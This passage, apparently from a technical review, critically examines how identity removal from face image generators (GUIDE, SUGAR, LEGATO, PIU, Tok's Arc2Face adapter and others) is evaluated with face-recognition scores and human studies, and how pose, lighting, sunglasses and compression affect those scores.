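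A picture can get a low score without showing a face. When Nguyen and colleagues trained SUGAR's replacement network without the term that keeps the 3D features close, the pictures collapsed into unrealistic patterns. The score for removed faces still improved, from 0.35 to −0.02, but retained faces scored −0.02 as well. Nguyen and colleagues also tried Selective Amnesia, an older method that turns removed faces into something like noise. CurricularFace couldn't score the results because they contained no face.

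Nguyen and colleagues argue that a removal method does not need to push the score as low as possible, since doing so damages other faces. But they write that no clear score marks the point at which people start to see a different person, so they asked people. It is also hard to decide when unwanted concepts in general have been removed. *A Survey on Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses a definition of removal that assumes a perfect judge of whether the concept is still present.

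### The human study

The study covered 20 removed people and 20 retained ones. In each question, participants saw the original person and five generated pictures, one of which came from that person's code, and had to pick the picture that showed the same person. Each of the 40 people appeared in a GUIDE version and a SUGAR version, for a total of 80 questions, plus six control questions. Nguyen and colleagues report 60 participants and 579 responses.

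For retained people, participants picked the right picture 86% of the time with SUGAR and 1.9% of the time with GUIDE. For removed people, the two methods did equally well, with 80 to 100% of participants failing to find the match, depending on the face. These results suggest that SUGAR's removed faces were as unrecognisable as GUIDE's, despite much higher face-recognition scores, and that GUIDE's retained faces were unrecognisable too.

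Participants chose the right picture for GUIDE's retained faces 1.9% of the time, far below the 20% expected from guessing among five pictures. Nguyen and colleagues report in the supplement that participants could also answer "None of the above" if they saw no likeness, which could explain the low score. Even guessing among all six answers would give about 17%, so participants weren't guessing. They must have mostly rejected the right picture in favour of "None of the above" or another face.

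The "none" option makes sense because somebody who sees a generated picture in real life can also decide that it shows nobody they know. But it makes the test less sensitive to a weak likeness. A participant who thinks the second picture looks a bit like the original, but isn't sure, may well answer "none". Without that option, the same participant would pick the second picture, and a match rate above 20% would reveal the remaining likeness. The failure rate of 80 to 100% therefore shows that participants did not confidently match the removed faces, but they may still have seen some resemblance.

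The other four pictures also made the task harder. They showed people who resembled the original, chosen with DeepFace, a face-recognition software library, to match in race and sex. This makes the 86% for SUGAR's retained faces more impressive, because participants had to tell the person from several lookalikes. It also means that failing to identify a removed face is less informative, since a partial likeness is easy to overlook next to four others.

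#### How many answers there were

The sample was small. The supplement gives 59 participants instead of 60, says 43 of them finished, and reports an average of six to seven responses per question. The control questions raise that average, because each participant was supposed to answer three of the six controls but only ten of the 80 main questions. The main questions received about 440 answers in total, or five to six each.

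With so few answers, nobody matching a face is weak evidence that it can't be matched. If 15% of people could match it, six participants would still all fail about 38% of the time. If the questions were spread evenly, each of the four groups (removed and retained, under each method) had about 110 answers, so GUIDE's 1.9% is around two correct answers and SUGAR's 86% is around 95, a gap too large to be chance. The finding that both methods hide removed faces equally well is less certain, because match rates of 5% and 12%, for example, would be hard to tell apart with 110 answers each. Answers from the same participant or about the same face also tend to be similar, so the effective number of answers is even smaller.

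#### Who the participants were

Nguyen and colleagues recruited participants from universities in several countries. They did not look for friends or relatives of the people in the pictures. Some pictures came from a celebrity collection, so participants may have known one or two faces, but the task was essentially matching unfamiliar faces. SUGAR's replacements can keep hair, glasses and skin colour, and this study did not test whether a friend would still recognise the original person.

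### Is there a threshold for people?

Comparing the scores with the human answers may not give a reliable threshold, because the closest available scores are averages with 20 people removed. The ranges below cover the three kinds of face that Nguyen and colleagues tested (FFHQ, CelebA-HQ and random).

| Faces | Average identity score | Participants who found the match |
|---|---|---|
| SUGAR, retained | 0.42 to 0.48 | 86% |
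| SUGAR, removed | 0.22 to 0.29 | 0 to 20%, depending on the face |
| GUIDE, retained | 0.12 to 0.23 | 1.9% |
| GUIDE, removed | −0.03 to 0.05 | 0 to 20%, depending on the face |

People matched the faces in the top row but few of the others, so the threshold seems to lie between 0.29 and 0.42. I wouldn't put much weight on that range, for several reasons.

The scores and the answers are both group averages, so they don't show how a particular picture's score relates to how many people matched it. A group averaging 0.45 could include pictures at 0.3 that everyone recognised, or the few failures could all involve the lowest-scoring pictures.

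These may also be the wrong averages for the study. The main paper describes pictures from one changed generator per method, which fits the runs that removed 20 people. The supplement, however, links the study to ten runs that each removed one person. In those runs, GUIDE's retained faces averaged 0.50, higher than any average in the table. If the study's pictures came from runs like these, participants failed to match faces that averaged 0.50, and the results don't support the supposed threshold.

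Nguyen and colleagues' own labels also overlap. SUGAR's removed face scored 0.358 when one FFHQ person was removed, and its retained faces averaged 0.358 when 50 were removed. They count the first result as a successful removal and the second as preserved identity, but no single threshold can make both labels correct.

Other researchers judge similar scores differently. *LEGATO* (Chen, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested GUIDE on one celebrity, using a replacement face partway between the celebrity's and the average face, so it still looked like the celebrity. The score was 0.22, slightly below SUGAR's 0.24 with 50 people removed, but the paper counted the removal as a failure. Other photographs of the same celebrity scored 0.55, which may be the better reason for counting it as a failure.

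Participants in the study could usually match faces from a group with fairly high scores, and lowering the average score from about 0.25 to about zero made no difference that the study could detect. The study provides little evidence about scores between 0.3 and 0.4, where a threshold would be most useful.

### Ranking methods by scores near zero

Later papers still rank methods by how low the score goes. LEGATO, the method from Chen and colleagues, leaves the original generator unchanged and adds small trainable layers, which cuts the number of trainable parameters from 28.2 million to 1.5 million. Like GUIDE, it uses ArcFace for the identity loss and CurricularFace for grading. Chen and colleagues compared it with GUIDE and four methods they adapted to the task.

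| Method | Random | In-domain | Out-of-domain | Other photographs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUIDE | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.23 |
| SalUn | 0.12 | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.19 |
| RG | 0.01 | 0.03 | −0.01 | 0.20 |
| DoCo | −0.03 | 0.02 | −0.03 | 0.16 |
| LoRA | 0.12 | −0.02 | −0.01 | 0.16 |
| LEGATO | −0.07 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.18 |

Chen and colleagues describe LEGATO's −0.07 on random faces as the best result. The first three columns run from 0.12 to −0.07, or angles of 83 to 94 degrees between embeddings. Training has almost no effect on differences in this range. A picture at −0.07 is no more "removed" than one at 0.01, because both are about as similar to the person as a stranger would be.

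An average similarity score slightly below zero can still reflect a real effect. Under GUIDE's rule, which LEGATO shares, the replacement lies on the opposite side of the average face from the person, so it may well differ in age, sex or face shape. That would make it less similar to the person than a randomly chosen stranger. But a person who wants to go unrecognised gains nothing from a replacement that is less similar than an ordinary stranger.

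In *ROVER* (2026), Huang, Chen and colleagues tested removing identities one after another. After two rounds, their method, ROVER, scored 0.10 on random faces, 0.04 in-domain and 0.05 out-of-domain, against 0.14, 0.12 and 0.14 for GUIDE. The reported spreads for GUIDE were 0.09, 0.10 and 0.06, larger than the gap between the methods in the first two cases. But the scores are averages over ten runs, which makes the differences more reliable than those spreads suggest, so ROVER probably does score lower. The comparison included no human judges, so it doesn't show whether people could see the difference.

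A simple way to judge such gaps is to see how much one method's score varies between papers. All four groups ran GUIDE on EG3D.

| Who ran GUIDE | Random | In-domain | Out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seo and colleagues | 0.14 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Nguyen and colleagues, one person removed | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.12 |
| Chen and colleagues | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| Huang, Chen and colleagues, two rounds | 0.14 | 0.12 | 0.14 |

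GUIDE's in-domain score ranges from 0.06 to 0.28, which is wider than the gap between the best and worst methods in any column of the LEGATO comparison. Much of this variation probably comes from the choice of people. A difference of 0.05 between two methods means little if choosing other test faces can shift the score by 0.2.

Percentages make small differences look large. With two people removed, Chen and colleagues report 0.26 for GUIDE and −0.02 for LEGATO, and give the gain as 108%. The drop from 0.26 to zero may matter, but the last 8% only measures how far the score went past zero. The abstract of *SUGAR* claims an improvement of up to 700% in how well the generator preserves other people. The five FFHQ rows average about 732%, but most of that comes from the row with 50 people removed, where SUGAR's 0.3583 is over 3,000% higher than GUIDE's 0.0115. GUIDE's score has a reported uncertainty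 of 0.0112, so that percentage could have been very different. The other four rows average 162%.

The scores on other photographs deserve more attention than the ones near zero. In Chen and colleagues' main comparison they range from 0.16 to 0.23, and no method lowers them to the level of strangers. When GUIDE removed two or three people, other photographs of them scored 0.42 and 0.47, above nearly all the match thresholds in the first section's table. LEGATO kept these scores at 0.19 and 0.20. The difference of more than 0.2 falls in a range where decisions often change between match and non-match, and it is much better evidence for LEGATO than its score of −0.07 on random faces.

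A low score also measures only what the generator draws at the time of the test. Huang, Chen and colleagues took generators that GUIDE had treated and trained them further on pictures resembling the removed people. The scores rose from 0.12–0.14 to 0.89–0.92, so the generators could again draw almost the same faces as before the removal.

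## Redirecting one identity to another in Arc2Face

Arc2Face, released in 2024, generates a face from an ArcFace embedding, whereas the generator in the GUIDE and SUGAR experiments uses its own latent code. The embedding is the only information Arc2Face receives about the person, so researchers can remove someone by mapping that person's embedding to somebody else's. They then often use ArcFace not only to describe the person but also to choose the replacement and score the result.

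### A face drawn from 512 numbers

*Arc2Face* (Paraperas Papantoniou, Lattas and colleagues, 2024) adapts Stable Diffusion, a widely used generator that turns random noise into a picture in small steps, guided by a text prompt. Arc2Face always uses the same short prompt, with the embedding in place of one word. The embedding has 512 numbers and Stable Diffusion uses 768 for each word, so the software fills the rest with zeros. The model was trained on about 21 million enlarged photographs of a million people from WebFace42M, then on two smaller sets of high-quality portraits. A number called the seed determines the starting noise, and different seeds give different pictures of the same face.

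For 500 invented faces that were not in the training data, Arc2Face's pictures scored 0.74 on average with the input face and 0.37 with the closest training photograph, so it was not just copying faces it had seen. Fifty people also compared its pictures of 30 faces with those of InstantID, another generator, and strongly preferred Arc2Face when asked which looked more like the input. The study compared two generators, so it doesn't show how often people would recognise the person, but it suggests that an ArcFace embedding holds a good deal of what strangers use to judge a likeness.

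The embedding also contains some information about expression and other temporary details. Paraperas Papantoniou and colleagues found that averaging the embeddings of several photographs of one person removes some of this information and slightly improves the likeness. Both removal studies below use averaged embeddings to represent a person.

### PIU and its choice of destination

PIU, a method from May 2026, retrains about 4% of Arc2Face's parameters so that one person's embedding produces another person's face. In *PIU*, Cancino Estrada, Díaz Lupone and colleagues (2026) argue that the replacement should be neither too similar to the original person nor too different, because a very similar face gives the training almost nothing to change and a very different one may degrade the generated images. PIU therefore averages each person's embeddings and picks a replacement at random from the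 people whose average has a similarity score of 0.19 to 0.21 with that of the person to be removed.

In a test on 20 people, the new pictures' average score against the removed person was 0.29 with destinations at 0.1, 0.39 with destinations at 0.2, and 0.46 with destinations at 0.3. Cancino Estrada and colleagues chose 0.2 because the pictures were better than at 0.1, although the removal was weaker.

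When the generator was trained to copy the destination's output, its pictures still scored 0.56 with the removed person in a test on ten people. PIU therefore sets its target past the destination, in the direction away from the removed person, much as GUIDE sets its target past the average face. This lowered the score to 0.30.

The main comparison covers 50 people, removed one at a time. The first two columns give average ArcFace scores between generated pictures and the averaged embedding of the person they should show.

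| Method | Removed person | Other people | Combined measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arc2Face, unchanged | 0.78 | 0.75 | 0.99 |
| SISS | 0.59 | 0.58 | 0.98 |
| UCE | 0.59 | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| WID | 0.32 | 0.44 | 49.28 |
| PIU | 0.31 | 0.72 | 88.96 |

Cancino Estrada and colleagues adapted three earlier methods, SISS, UCE and WID, to Arc2Face. The combined measure uses no threshold and matches each picture to the person whose averaged embedding is closest. It divides the share of other people's pictures matched to the right person by the share of the removed person's pictures still matched to the removed person, after adding 0.01 to the second share to avoid dividing by zero. A perfect score is 100. If one in 25 of the removed person's pictures is still matched to that person, the score drops to 20, even if everyone else's pictures are matched correctly.

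UCE cut the removed person's score from 0.78 to 0.59, but the combined measure hardly changed because almost every picture was still closer to the removed person than to anyone else. PIU's value of 89 on that measure means that very few of its pictures were still closest to the removed person. They did keep some similarity, averaging a score of 0.31 with the removed person, whereas a picture exactly at the destination would score about 0.2. Whether 0.31 counts as a match depends on the threshold, which the combined measure does not use.

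### Four rules for choosing the destination

Three months after PIU, *The Nearest Target Is the Wrong One* (Tok, 2026) tested how the choice of destination identity affects removal. Tok tried to reproduce PIU but got no usable result, which may have been the fault of the reproduction. Tok instead built a simpler tool, an adapter with 8,192 parameters that changes the embedding before Arc2Face receives it. The generator is unchanged, so anyone who runs Arc2Face without the adapter can still generate the removed person's face.

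The test was deliberately hard. Tok took the nearly 6,000 people with at least 15 usable pictures in CelebA, a large set of celebrity photographs, and ranked them by how close their three nearest neighbours were in ArcFace's embedding space. The 30 people chosen for removal came from the most easily confused 0.5%. Their results therefore show how redirection can fail, but not how often it fails for people in general.

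For each person, Tok trained four adapters, each using a different rule to choose a destination from the three neighbours: the nearest, the middle one, the least similar or a random one. Arc2Face then generated 24 pictures with each adapter, using three photographs with eight seeds each. The re-identification rate is the share of these pictures that still counted as the removed person.

| Destination | Average similarity to the removed person | Re-identification rate | People with no matches |
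|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest | 0.87 | 51.9% | 9 of 30 |
| Random | 0.55 | 25.8% | 20 of 30 |
| Middle | 0.34 | 2.6% | 28 of 30 |
| Least similar | 0.29 | 0.0% | 30 of 30 |

The better removal did not damage other people's faces. Under each of the four rules, about 89% of the pictures of people who were not meant to be removed still matched the right person.

Tok presents the result as a warning against earlier work that favours nearby destinations. Although PIU uses the word "proximity", its destinations at 0.2 are further from the removed person than even Tok's least similar ones. Cancino Estrada and colleagues had already rejected the rule that failed.

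### Were the nearest neighbours different people?

The similarity of 0.87 is suspiciously high for two different people. Cancino Estrada and colleagues found that two photographs in CelebA-HQ, a high-quality version of CelebA, almost always show the same person if they score above 0.6. When a photograph's closest match showed somebody else, the score was typically around 0.25. Averaged embeddings tend to score higher than single photographs, so these figures are only a rough guide to Tok's 0.87. But the middle neighbour averages just 0.34, far below the nearest.

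CelebA may list some people under two names, in which case the nearest rule would redirect a person to another set of their own photographs. Tok's other figures fit this explanation. Under the nearest rule, 51.9% of the pictures matched the removed person and 48.0% were closest to the destination, a nearly even split. Pictures made from the destination's own photographs matched the destination only 54% of the time, compared with 98% for randomly chosen people who should stay. Very close lookalikes could produce the same pattern, so these figures don't prove that the labels are wrong. Looking at the 30 pairs would probably show which explanation is right.

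If many of the pairs are duplicates, the 51.9% reflects CelebA's labels more than how far away a destination needs to be. The random rule's 25.8% would then mostly reflect how often it picked the nearest neighbour. The averages would also provide little evidence about destinations at 0.5 or 0.6 that are different people. Checking that the destination is a different person would still be worthwhile.

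### A rate of zero with scores above the threshold

Tok set the threshold at 0.1465, the 238th-highest score among 23,856 different-person pairs of real photographs. Accepting one more pair would have taken the false match rate over the 1% target. This threshold is lower than most of those in the first section, so it should make removal harder.

Under the least similar rule, the generated pictures had a median score of 0.23 with the removed person, so at least half of them scored well above the threshold of 0.1465. The re-identification rate is still zero because a picture counts as the removed person only if its score with that person reaches the threshold and that person is also the closest match in a gallery of seven people. The gallery contains the removed person, the three neighbours and three people chosen at random, so the destination is always in it.

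Suppose a picture scores 0.70 with the destination, 0.23 with the removed person and less than 0.15 with the other five. The destination is closest, so the picture does not count as a match for the removed person. Without the destination in the gallery, the removed person would be closest, and the same picture would count as a match because 0.23 is above the threshold. A company searching its staff photographs, for example, might have the removed person on file but not the destination.

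Without the second condition, the rate under the least similar rule would be at least 50% instead of zero. Tok acknowledges that a person can avoid being matched in the gallery while the score stays above the threshold. A second check compared the pictures with all 5,964 eligible people, and every picture in which the detector found a face still matched its destination. But that gallery also included the destination, so the check doesn't show what would happen if the destination were left out.

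#### Averages and pairs

The threshold comes from scores between two single photographs, but Tok scores each generated picture against the average embedding of three photographs. Tok warns that the similarities between removed people and their destinations, which also use averages, are not directly comparable with the threshold, and the same caution applies to the 0.23. Averaging cancels some of what is particular to each photograph, so a face that slightly resembles all three scores higher against their average than it typically would against one of them.

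The use of averages is unlikely to explain why the median is above the threshold. As a rough calculation, if the three photographs score 0.6 with one another, their average has a length of about 0.86 before scaling. A picture that scores 0.23 against the scaled average then scores about 0.20 on average with the individual photographs. For that figure to fall to 0.1465, the three photographs would have to score only about 0.11 with one another, which is very low for one person.

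#### Which condition is fairer?

A good argument for Tok's second condition is that the destination is a neighbour of the removed person, with an average similarity of 0.29. Many real photographs of the destination would probably score above 0.1465 with the removed person too, so using a threshold alone would count two different people as the same. A threshold with a false match rate of 1% among ordinary pairs can have a far higher rate among people chosen for being easy to confuse.

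For a privacy claim, though, the gallery makes the test easier to pass, because a system that verifies one claimed identity has no destination to compare with. At the 1% setting, such a system would accept at least half of the pictures as the removed person. At a stricter setting, such as the ArcFace threshold of 0.356 in *Peepers & Pixels*, it would probably reject most of them. Reporting the share of pictures above several thresholds, and the closest match when the destination is left out of the gallery, would let readers judge both cases.

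The destination's privacy also suffers, because under the least similar rule the removed person's photographs reliably produce pictures that match another real person. Tok recommends against using this in practice and suggests invented faces or consenting people as destinations.

### Eight seeds, missing faces and other photographs

A determined user can try many seeds and keep the best picture, so an average rate can hide a leak. Tok therefore also counted how often at least one of eight seeds gave a match. There were three photographs of each of the 30 people, giving 90 sets of eight pictures. At least one picture matched in 66.7% of sets for the nearest destination, 31.1% for a random one, 6.7% for the middle one and 0% for the least similar.

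Under the nearest rule, matches were concentrated in certain people and photographs. Only two-thirds of the sets contained a match, whereas more than 99% would have if each picture had an independent 51.9% chance of matching. In the sets with a match, nearly four in five pictures matched. A user who fails with one photograph of a removed person may therefore gain little from trying more seeds.

The least similar rule produced no leaks, which is reassuring, but it was tested on just 30 people. Even if the true leak rate were 9%, a sample of 30 would contain no leaks about 6% of the time.

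Tok leaves out pictures in which the detector finds no face. For the least-similar rule, this removes ten of 720 pictures, and counting all ten as leaks would raise the re-identification rate only to 1.4%. The exclusion matters little because Tok lowered the detector's confidence setting for grading from the usual 0.5 to 0.1. In early trials at 0.5, the detector missed so many faces that the results depended mostly on the detector.

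A larger gap is that Arc2Face generated the test pictures from the same three photographs used to train the adapter. Tok used separate photographs only for the gallery. GUIDE worked less well on other photographs of the same people, so testing on new photographs might have produced some matches here too. PIU's evaluation, by contrast, held back about a third of each removed person's photographs for testing.

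The 2025 Genμ challenge tests for leaks more widely. Entrants remove visual concepts from Stable Diffusion, an image generator (Genμ Challenge, *About the Challenge*). If the concept is golden retrievers, for instance, the model should still draw other dogs, but it should not draw golden retrievers even when a user asks for them indirectly or with a prompt designed to get round the removal. *Genm* (Thakral, Pathak and colleagues, 2025) combines five accuracies into one score: erasing the concept, keeping unrelated concepts, keeping similar ones, and resisting each of the two kinds of evasive prompt.

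The score is a harmonic mean, so a single weak result lowers it sharply. Four accuracies of 90% and one of 10% give a score of 35%, whereas their ordinary average is 74%. Arc2Face doesn't accept free text, but an equivalent test could use new photographs or blends of the removed person's embedding with someone else's.

### The second check with AdaFace

Because Arc2Face, the adapter and the grading all depend on ArcFace, a method could in principle lower ArcFace's scores without changing the face much. Tok regraded the same pictures with AdaFace and set a separate threshold for it. The re-identification rates were 49.5%, 22.9%, 1.9% and 0.0%, in the same order as the table above. Across the 120 combinations of person and rule, the two recognisers' rates had a correlation of 0.94 and differed by an average of 4.6 percentage points.

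This makes it unlikely that the differences between the four rules are specific to ArcFace's scores. Some of the agreement comes from easy cases, since the rate was zero with both recognisers for 84 of the 120 combinations. The check also doesn't test the choice of destinations, because Tok chose them with ArcFace for both sets of results. AdaFace's zero comes from the same two-part rule, so it doesn't show whether AdaFace's scores with the removed person were above its threshold.

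Cancino Estrada and colleagues also repeated their test with AdaFace, and PIU's average score for removed people was 0.31 with both recognisers. This again confirms that the pictures moved away from the removed person but kept some similarity.

### What people saw in a related test

Tok did not ask people whether they could recognise anyone in the pictures. In *IREU*, Shi, Zhang and Yang (2026) did ask people this about pictures from a different kind of generator, and their results give some idea of what a score of 0.23 might mean to a stranger. They used FastComposer, which takes a photograph and a text prompt. FastComposer represents the photograph with CLIP, a general network for matching images and text, so the face recogniser used for scoring is not used to generate the face.

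IREU retrains only the network that processes the photograph. It first swaps another face onto the photograph and finds the 40% of numbers in the CLIP embedding that change most. It then pushes those numbers away from the original person and leaves the rest alone. Shi and colleagues compared IREU with BIA, an earlier removal method, and with a simple baseline that shifts all the numbers.

They also asked 54 participants whether the two pictures in each of 12 pairs, one made before removal and one after, showed the same person. The table lists their answers beside two CurricularFace scores for the pictures made after removal.

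| Method and number of people removed | Score with the input photograph | Score with the picture before removal | Answers of "same person" |
|---|---|---|---|
| IREU, one | 0.01 | 0.21 | 7% |
| Baseline, one | 0.03 | 0.03 | 8% |
| BIA, one | 0.05 | 0.30 | 28% |
| Baseline, five | 0.02 | 0.13 | 12% |
| IREU, five | 0.02 | 0.23 | 13% |
| BIA, five | 0.15 | 0.43 | 59% |

Reporting only the first score would make BIA look successful and miss most of the likeness that participants saw. With one person removed, BIA scored 0.05, about as low as two strangers, yet 28% of the answers were "same person". With five people removed, it scored 0.15 and the share was 59%. The first score compares the new picture with the input photograph, but participants compared it with the picture generated before the removal. The second score uses the same comparison that participants made, and it was 0.30 for BIA with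 one person removed and 0.43 with five.

The answers follow the second score fairly well. Between 0.03 and 0.23, only 7 to 13% of answers were "same person", with no clear trend. The share rises to 28% at 0.30 and 59% at 0.43. This roughly agrees with SUGAR's human study, in which few participants could match faces from groups that averaged below 0.3. However, this pattern is based on only six averages. Both pictures in a pair may also have shown similar clothes and surroundings if they came from the same prompt, which could have led some participants to answer "same person".

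Tok's median of 0.23 falls in the range where few of these participants thought the faces belonged to the same person. The comparison is rough, because the scores come from different recognisers and Tok's pictures were meant to look like one of the removed person's closest lookalikes. Strangers might confuse the lookalike with the removed person more often than one would expect from the score.

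## Photographs taken in different poses and lighting

Two photographs of one person usually score well below 1, even if both are unedited. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a study of putting one person's face onto another's performance, compared a real photograph of each of 240 people with 24 other photographs of the same person. The average score was 0.68 with ArcFace and 0.66 with AdaFace. Photographs of different people averaged 0.01 with both recognisers.

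An edit that removes someone's identity may also turn the head, change the lighting or blur the picture, and each of these can lower the score by itself. The drop in score after an edit is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how far the score falls between photographs of the same person that differ only in pose, lighting or sharpness.

### Benchmarks for pose and age

Several benchmarks test whether a recogniser can tell if two photographs show the same person, and they differ mainly in how unlike the two photographs are. In *Towards Large-Scale Pose-Invariant Face Recognition Using Face Defrontalization*, Mesec and Jović (2025) estimated the head angles in some of these benchmarks. Yaw, the turn of the head to the left or right, differs on average by 28 degrees between the two photographs in an LFW pair and by 69 degrees in a frontal-to-profile pair from CFP-FP.

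The CFP collection also has a frontal-only test with the same 500 people, so comparing it with the frontal-to-profile test isolates the effect of pose fairly well. Mesec and Jović's ArcFace recogniser was right on 99.8% of the frontal pairs and 97.9% of the frontal-to-profile pairs, so it made about ten times as many errors when one photograph was in profile.

*AdaSin* (2025) trained ArcFace, CurricularFace and AdaFace on the same photographs with the same 50-layer network. The table shows the percentage of pairs each one classified correctly.

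| Test | Main difference within pairs | ArcFace | CurricularFace | AdaFace |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ordinary web photographs | 99.82 | 99.78 | 99.82 |
| AgeDB-30 | at least 30 years | 98.10 | 97.92 | 98.07 |
| CALFW | age | 96.12 | 95.97 | 95.98 |
| CFP-FP | frontal and profile | 98.03 | 97.30 | 98.21 |
| CPLFW | pose | 92.45 | 92.20 | 92.55 |

ArcFace made about 40 times as many errors on CPLFW as on LFW. It did much better on CFP-FP despite its large pose angles, so something besides the angle must make CPLFW hard. The choice of loss matters little in comparison, since the three recognisers score within 0.35 points of one another on every test except CFP-FP.

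The photographs in the IJB-C benchmark vary in pose, lighting and blur, so its results don't show which of these caused an error. With the threshold set to allow one false match per 100,000 different-person comparisons, You et al. found that ArcFace accepted 95.38% of same-person comparisons and the newer LVFace accepted 97.00%. Newer recognisers have therefore reduced these errors but not eliminated them.

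All these percentages depend only on which side of a threshold each score falls. With a threshold of 0.3, a recogniser's accuracy stays the same if its same-person scores drop from 0.7 to 0.4. In a removal study, a drop of that size could easily be mistaken for an effect of the edit.

### How the score falls as the head turns

Multi-PIE, a dataset made for studying pose, has over 750,000 photographs of 337 people, taken in a controlled setting from 15 angles and under 19 kinds of lighting. Mesec and Jović used photographs of 137 of these people to test how often two ArcFace recognisers ranked the right person first. They trained one in the usual way and the other with artificial profile views added to the training photographs.

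| Yaw | Usual training | With artificial profiles |
|---|---|---|
| 15° to 45° | 100% | 100% |
| 60° | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| 75° | 95.6% | 97.0% |
| 90° | 70.0% | 78.6% |

*Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* (2022) tested verification on Multi-PIE, with a threshold set for one false match in 1,000. ArcFace rejected no same-person comparisons when the head was turned 45 degrees and about 35% at 90 degrees. A smaller network trained with the same loss rejected about 6% at 45 degrees and about 60% at 90 degrees.

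Accuracy at 45 degrees was perfect in both tests of the standard ArcFace recognisers, but the score had probably already dropped at that angle. Schulz, Funk and colleagues measured the score itself in *Longitudinal Study of Facial Biometrics at the BEZ* (2025). In a photo studio at the BEZ, a German biometrics test centre, they recorded each volunteer with 13 cameras and compared the frontal picture with the others from the same recording, so expression, hair and age were the same. The scores below come from a commercial recogniser with a scale from 0 to 1 and a threshold of 0.755.

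| Camera position | Average score | Software could not process the face | Total rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15° to either side | 0.995 | 0.04 to 0.20% | 0.04 to 0.20% |
| 45° to either side | 0.976 to 0.978 | 1.0 to 1.3% | 1.0 to 1.3% |
| 45° above | 0.939 | 6.4% | 7.3% |
| 45° below | 0.891 | 11.6% | 17.1% |

At 45 degrees to the side, the average score fell, but only one comparison in the whole test dropped below the threshold. Views from above and below lowered scores far more than views from the side. Benchmarks that sort pictures only by yaw don't show this, and neither would a removal study that checked only whether the head had turned left or right.

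The drops look small because this recogniser gives nearly all same-person pairs scores close to 1. They can't be converted into drops on ArcFace's scale, but they can be compared with the scores for two pairs of identical twins among the volunteers. Frontal photographs of one twin and the other scored 0.964 on average, which is higher than the average for a frontal photograph and one taken from 45 degrees below of the same person.

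*FaithfulFaces* (2026) measured ArcFace and CurricularFace scores in generated videos, grouping the frames into 30-degree bands of yaw. For all the video generators it compared, scores generally fell as faces turned towards profile. This may be partly because the generators draw a worse likeness in profile and partly because the recognisers score profile views lower. Scores for real photographs at the same angles would help to separate these two causes.

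### Lighting, sunglasses, compression and age

Lighting alone seems to have little effect on the accuracy of modern recognisers. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, ArcFace rejected only about 1% of same-person comparisons when the lighting changed or something covered part of the face, and *An Evaluation of Forensic Facial Recognition* (2023) found no loss of accuracy in low light on synthetic faces. These are error rates, though, so the similarity scores may have fallen without dropping below the threshold for a match.

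Tian, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of Sunglasses on One-to-Many Facial Identification Accuracy*, used an app to add dark glasses to about 15,000 good photographs. For each photograph, they took the best score with another picture of the same person and subtracted the best score with a picture of anyone else. Sunglasses narrowed this gap by about 0.19 with both ArcFace and AdaFace, mostly by lowering the same-person score. With the sunglasses added, ArcFace still ranked the right person first every time.

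Tian and colleagues then chose a level of blur that had about as much effect as the sunglasses. With AdaFace, blur and sunglasses together narrowed the gap by 0.36 to 0.37, almost the sum of their separate effects. With both, ArcFace began to make mistakes, ranking the wrong person first for 3.7% of the women and 0.9% of the men. If most of a 0.36 narrowing came from a fall in the same-person score, a pair that normally scored 0.68 would score only a little above 0.3.

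Low resolution can have a larger effect. *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research* compared passport-quality pictures with surveillance images taken at three distances. ArcFace rejected none of the same-person comparisons at the closest distance, but about 65% at the furthest, where the face was around 20 pixels high.

Compression can lower the score even when both pictures come from the same photograph. *Toward Sub-1 kB Identity-Preserving Face Compression* compressed face images to 1,024 bytes, about what fits in a barcode on an identity document. The median identity score after compression was 0.96 with JPEG-AI, a recent format that uses a neural network, but 0.61 with ordinary JPEG and 0.59 with JPEG 2000. Few privacy studies would compress images this much, but if researchers save edited and unedited pictures in different formats, they could still mistake some of the drop caused by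 compression for removal of identity.

Ageing over a few years has a smaller effect. Schulz and colleagues followed their volunteers for nearly three years. The commercial recogniser's average score was about 0.009 lower during the first year and 0.016 lower during the third, and scores varied more from day to day than over the whole period. ArcFace and AdaFace scores fell more steeply, but each recogniser has its own scale, so the declines aren't directly comparable. *OODFace* (2024) found that shifting a face's apparent age lowered ArcFace's accuracy by two to three points. Artificially changing a face's age may also change the identity a little, so photographs of people who have really aged are better evidence.

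### Why profile views are difficult

Alignment is part of the problem, because a profile hides one eye and one corner of the mouth, two of the five landmarks used to line up the crop. The detector has to estimate their positions, and errors shift or distort the crop. Mesec and Jović found detection in profile so inconsistent that they instead aligned their profile training pictures using the top of the nose, the visible corner of the mouth and a spot near the ear.

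Better landmarks would not solve the whole problem. In *Eight Years of Face Recognition Research*, ArcFace rejected 35% of comparisons at 90 degrees even though the landmarks had been marked by hand. Alignment may still have contributed, because the researchers had to line up profiles using only one eye and one corner of the mouth, and they found suitable positions for these by trial and error.

A profile also hides half the face. *An Experimental Evaluation of Covariates Effects on Unconstrained Face Verification* (2018) found that accuracy dropped much faster once the yaw of two photographs differed by more than 30 degrees. It also concluded that one extreme view is enough to make a comparison unreliable, whatever the difference in angle. The recognisers it tested are old, but a profile shows no more of the face to newer ones, so comparing one profile with another may help less than one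 would hope.

Recognisers are also trained on few profiles. You et al. describe the faces in WebFace42M as turned by up to 45 degrees, and those in Glint360K by up to 75. When Mesec and Jović replaced about 20% of the training photographs with artificial faces turned to 90 degrees, accuracy at that angle on Multi-PIE rose from 70.0% to 78.6%. This eliminated more than a quarter of the errors without any change to the network or the alignment of the test pictures. Real profiles might have helped more, since the artificial ones did not preserve the lighting well.

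Sunglasses are similarly rare. Tian and colleagues estimated that people wear them in 3.8% of the pictures in WebFace4M. Their recognisers made fewer identification errors when the training set included more pictures of people wearing sunglasses.

### Strangers and identical twins

People who don't know a face also struggle when the photograph changes. *Peepers & Pixels* describes two standard tests. In the Glasgow Face Matching Test, 300 untrained people compared sharp, well-lit frontal photographs and were right 89.9% of the time. The same-person pairs came from a single session with two cameras. The Kent Face Matching Test uses a passport-style picture and a less controlled student photograph, taken about nine months apart on average. Accuracy was 66% for both same-person and different-person pairs.

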